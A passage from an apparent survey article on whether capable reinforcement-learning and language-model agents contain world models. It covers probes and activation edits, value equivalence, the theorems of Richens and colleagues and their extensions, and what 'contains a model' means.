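where Δv is a difference in values and Δh is the matching difference in activations. In Grid, these differences came from pairs of prompts that were identical except that one square was blocked in one and free in the other. To favour an action, the researchers chose the change in values they wanted, multiplied it by B and added the result to the activations. In the later layers, this shifted the models' preferences more reliably than the probe's direction did. Random or shuffled edits of the same size did not consistently have that effect.

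So the direction from which a probe can read a value may differ from the one that can change the model's choices. Combining the two methods, with the probe picking an action and the matrix supplying the edit, improved results for every model on both tasks. Some of the gains in Grid were small, such as six extra maps out of 100 for GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers also replaced moves into known obstacles with the best-scoring valid move, which could account for part of the gain if the unguided agents did not get the same correction.

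The results may not apply to agents that reason at length before acting. The two Qwen models have no separate reasoning mode, GPT-OSS-20B ran at its lowest reasoning effort setting, and the probes read activations before the models generated any text.

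## What good performance implies about an agent's model of its world

Probes and edits show what one network encodes. Theorists have asked more generally whether good performance by itself proves that an agent has learned how its world works. A high score on one fixed task proves little, but if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy must contain enough information to reconstruct the environment's rules.

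### Different policies with the same score

An agent's expected return is the average return over all possible episodes, weighted by their probabilities:

J(π) = Σ P(τ | π) · R(τ)

Here π is the policy, τ is a complete episode and R(τ) is its return. P(τ | π) is the product of the probability of the starting state, the probability that the policy chooses each action in the episode, and the probability that the environment responds with each next state. This calculation doesn't depend on what the policy would do in situations that never arise. Two policies that make the same choices in every situation they reach therefore have the same expected return, however much they differ elsewhere.

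Two policies that differ only in rarely reached situations also have similar expected returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1, and an episode has probability p of reaching a situation where the policies differ, their expected returns differ by at most p.

Suppose that an agent has to choose between two doors, one of which hides a prize worth 1 point. A lamp lights up above the correct door, and an arrow on the floor also points to a door. In training, the arrow always points to the correct one. An experimenter then changes the arrow and leaves the lamp alone. These are the expected scores of three policies:

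| Policy | Training | Arrow set at random | Arrow reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Follow the arrow | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Choose at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No number of extra episodes of the training game could distinguish the first two policies. Training left the same kind of ambiguity for the Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle and the CoinRun agents that ran past the moved coin.

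The training score still rules out random choice. We could infer more from it if the game had no second cue, as was probably true of most of Allchin's automata, where high reward without knowledge of the state was rare.

As with Pong, though, changing the game can't show whether a network that follows the arrow also encodes the lamp.

### What a useful model can leave out

An agent may also have good reason to ignore some true facts about its world. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the calculation that a planner repeats when it evaluates a policy:

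new v(s) = expected value of [ r + γ · v(s′) ]

Here v is the current estimate of each state's value, and the average is over the policy's actions and the model's predicted next states s′. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value estimates if this calculation gives the same results with both. An agent that will only ever use those policies and estimates loses nothing by learning the simpler model.

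*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows et al., 2026) gives the example of a maze with a single goal, where a square's value depends only on its distance from the goal. With γ = 0.9, two squares three steps from the goal are each worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. A model that predicts the agent will reach the wrong one of these squares still predicts the right value.

Grimm and colleagues tested the idea on small tasks, including a grid of four rooms, a ball-catching game and balancing a pole on a cart. They limited the models' size so that none could capture everything. Agents that planned with models trained for value equivalence mostly beat those whose models were trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible, especially when the models were very small. They argue that MuZero's success rests on the same principle, since its model learns to predict values and moves, not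 the next screen.

If a probe can't find a fact in an Atari network, the agent may not have needed that fact to play well. The omission becomes a problem when someone changes the goal to one that depends on the missing fact.

A model that has to serve more purposes can leave out less. In a world with ten states and four actions, the transition table has 40 rows, one for each pair of state and action. Each row has ten probabilities that add up to 1, so the table has 360 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues prove an upper bound on how many of these numbers can still vary in a value-equivalent model. If the set of policies covers all four actions, each additional independent value estimate lowers the bound by 40, and with ten of them only the true table remains.

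### The theorem of Richens and colleagues

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent with sufficiently varied abilities must learn its environment's dynamics. The proof assumes only that the agent is competent, so it applies whatever the agent's architecture and whether or not its designers gave it a model.

Their agent receives a goal as an input, along with everything that has happened so far. A simple goal is to take some action now, to be in some state at the next step, or to reach some state eventually. Longer goals put these in sequence, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer a choice of sequences, as when a robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must satisfy

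chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

where δ is its failure rate. If the best possible policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, for example, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The theorem also makes assumptions about the environment. It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and does not choose its actions at random. Under these conditions, the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

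|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a true probability of 0.3, the formula gives these limits:

| Goal depth | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.06 |

The last row is the most surprising, because even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could must have learned accurate dynamics if it can do so for very long goals. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. At depth 101 with δ = 0.1, the error for a transition with probability 0.001 could be almost 0.005, so the agent may know very little about it.

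### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that a character in a game can jump from a ledge, and that it lands on a platform with probability 0.3. After each jump it can return to the ledge and try again. An experimenter gives the agent a choice of two goals:

- step left first, then make ten jumps and land at most r of them
- step right first, then make ten jumps and land more than r of them

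The agent's first step shows which goal it has chosen. With r = 2, the chance of landing at most two jumps is 38%, so stepping right is best. With r = 3, the chance of landing at most three is 65%, so stepping left is best. An optimal agent therefore switches from right to left between r = 2 and r = 3, which happens only if the probability of landing a jump is between about 0.26 and 0.36. Goals with more jumps give a finer estimate of this probability. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, so the error also depends on δ.

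The experimenter repeats this for every transition to build an approximate model of the whole environment, without looking inside the agent. The proof only requires the agent to be good at a small set of bets like these, not at every possible goal.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. An agent that jumps because jumping succeeds 30% of the time and climbing 20% would make the same choice if jumping succeeded 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot derive a useful bound on any transition probability from the policy of an optimal agent of this kind.

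The procedure was also tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The procedure still recovered the transitions with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

People have long cited the "good regulator" theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem counts any deterministic policy as a model, even one that takes the same action in every state. Their own result is much more demanding, because the recovered model has to predict what the environment will do.

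### Robustness and causal models

A related theorem concerns changes to the environment rather than the goal, which makes it closer to tests such as HackAtari. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that has one fixed objective and faces many changes to its environment. The experimenter might fix a variable at a certain value, shift it, or hide it from the agent. The agent knows what has changed but can't retrain. If it makes the best decision after every such change, then in almost all environments its decisions are enough to identify the causal relations among all the variables that affect its reward. If its decisions are only nearly optimal, they are enough to identify an approximate version, which may omit weak causal links.

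In the game with two doors, an agent that follows the arrow fails as soon as the arrow moves independently. To do well after every possible change, an agent would have to represent how the prize, the lamp and the arrow are connected, not only that they usually agree.

This requires more than achieving many goals in an unchanging world. In the later paper, Richens and colleagues point out that an agent could plan perfectly from a table of transition probabilities without knowing which of two simultaneous changes caused the other.

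The proof covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as classifying an image or diagnosing a patient. This excludes ordinary games, where each action changes what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, but they do not prove it.

### Do game benchmarks meet the conditions?

A game suite tests something much narrower than these theorems require. A DQN agent's only objective is the score of one game, and it has no input through which an experimenter could offer it a bet. Combining results from 57 games doesn't help when each game has its own agent, because none of those agents has shown that it can achieve varied goals in its own game. A multi-game agent such as ScaleZero still pursues only one objective in each game.

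A single policy also contains limited information. In the world with ten states and four actions, a policy that depends only on the current state is a list of ten choices, which takes 20 bits to write down. That is far too few bits to specify 360 probabilities with any precision.

The environments often break the theorem's assumptions too. Atari agents don't see the full state. Some Sokoban moves are irreversible, so the player can't get from every state to every other. Language-model agents are closer to the kind of agent the theorem describes because they accept goals in words, but benchmarks like ARC-AGI-3 score them on only one objective per game.

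The theorems also don't show that an agent with a low score lacks a model. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, an agent could know its environment well but plan badly.

An agent's action values can reveal more than its choices do. Letcher and colleagues show that in a finite world without randomness, exact action values for almost any single reward function determine every transition. The value of arriving in a state s′ is r(s′) + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the expected return from there. If no two states have the same arrival value, an experimenter can find where an action leads by matching the action's value to a state's arrival value.

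"Almost any" excludes reward functions that create ties, like the one in the maze. Game scores probably create many near-ties, since two Pong screens can differ in ways that don't affect the next point. The method also fails if the errors in the agent's values are too large compared with the gaps between states, and those gaps could be tiny in a game with millions of states. In worlds with randomness, the general guarantee requires at least as many goals as states. For any number of states from four up, Letcher and colleagues construct worlds where a single reward is not enough, even with the action values of every policy at every discount factor.

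In practice, a few goals were enough to recover a surprisingly accurate model. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm, Reacher, to any of four positions. They then fitted a model of the arm's motion to each agent's action values. The values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the fitted model's error was only 0.00012. New policies trained entirely inside this model were close to optimal on the simulated arm, even when the goal was to reach a certain speed, which the original agents had never trained to do.

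Across networks of different sizes, the rank correlation between an agent's return and the error of its fitted model was −0.98. This suggests that the fitted models' accuracy came from what the agents had learned and not just from the fitting method. The correlation is also the strongest evidence here that a higher score goes with a better model, but it comes from one simple task in which the agents saw the full state. Letcher and colleagues have not tested whether their method works in very large environments.

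### Imperfect agents and hidden states

Even a very capable agent is unlikely to be equally reliable at every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for any suboptimal agent that ignores the past when it acts, and any failure rate below 1, there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which the agent fails more often. This does not contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which requires a bound on the failure rate only up to a chosen depth. But it means that this requirement is harder to satisfy at the depths where the theorem guarantees the most accurate model.

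Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. If the agent does well on bets about a particular transition, its choices determine the transition's probability with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/n for small δ, instead of 1/√n. For a probability of 0.3, depth n = 101 and δ = 0.01, they limit the error to 0.007, while the original formula gives 0.065. But to certify a transition, the experimenter must already know its true probability or have a good estimate of it. They also show that, for goals at which the agent does badly, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks competent.

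A maze with 625 states contained a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. A yes-or-no answer to whether this agent "has a world model" would leave out this difference.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions. The theorem still holds for agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below 0.5, since an agent with δ = 0.5 could toss a coin for every bet and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that bets between two sequences are enough, such as landing one jump against missing several in a row.

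The theorem still holds when the agent can't see the full state, even if every state looks the same to it. In the proof, the best policy for each bet is to make the right first move and then act at random, which eventually produces the required number of tries. The agent has to know which side of the bet is more likely to win, but not which state it is in, and as Cifuentes notes, it could achieve a goal without realising it.

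This result depends on the goals referring to the true states of the world, which the agent may be unable to see. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, the agent could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if agents had to reach their goals quickly. The result therefore only weakly supports the idea that a good Atari player must have worked out the parts of the game it can't see.

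### A model in the policy or in the activations

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that the term "world model" is still ambiguous and covers anything from learned simulators to video generators. In the theorems, "contains a model" means that someone could calculate the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's behaviour. Interpretability researchers usually mean by the same phrase that a network's activations represent the world, and often that the network uses this representation to choose its actions.

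Richens and colleagues prove only the first of these, and they state that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. The word "need" in the title of the conference version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), is easier to misread as claiming this than "contain".

They do argue that the model must also be encoded in the activations, because the activations determine the policy. That is true of the activations for many goals taken together, but not necessarily of those at any one moment. To choose between landing at most three jumps and landing more than three, a network only has to determine whether the probability of landing is below about 0.36. The experimenter gets a precise estimate by combining many such choices. A probe trained on the activations for one choice might not recover the number 0.3.

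In principle, a huge table listing the right first move for every bet would also pass the test. One could calculate the transition probabilities from the table, although no entry would state one. A real network can't store that many answers, so it may well learn something more compact that resembles an ordinary model. But that is a guess about how networks learn, and the theorem doesn't depend on it.

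The Sokoban agents show that the two meanings can also diverge in the other direction. They were trained on a single objective in a world with irreversible moves, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Yet researchers found plans in the agents' activations and changed their behaviour by editing those plans.
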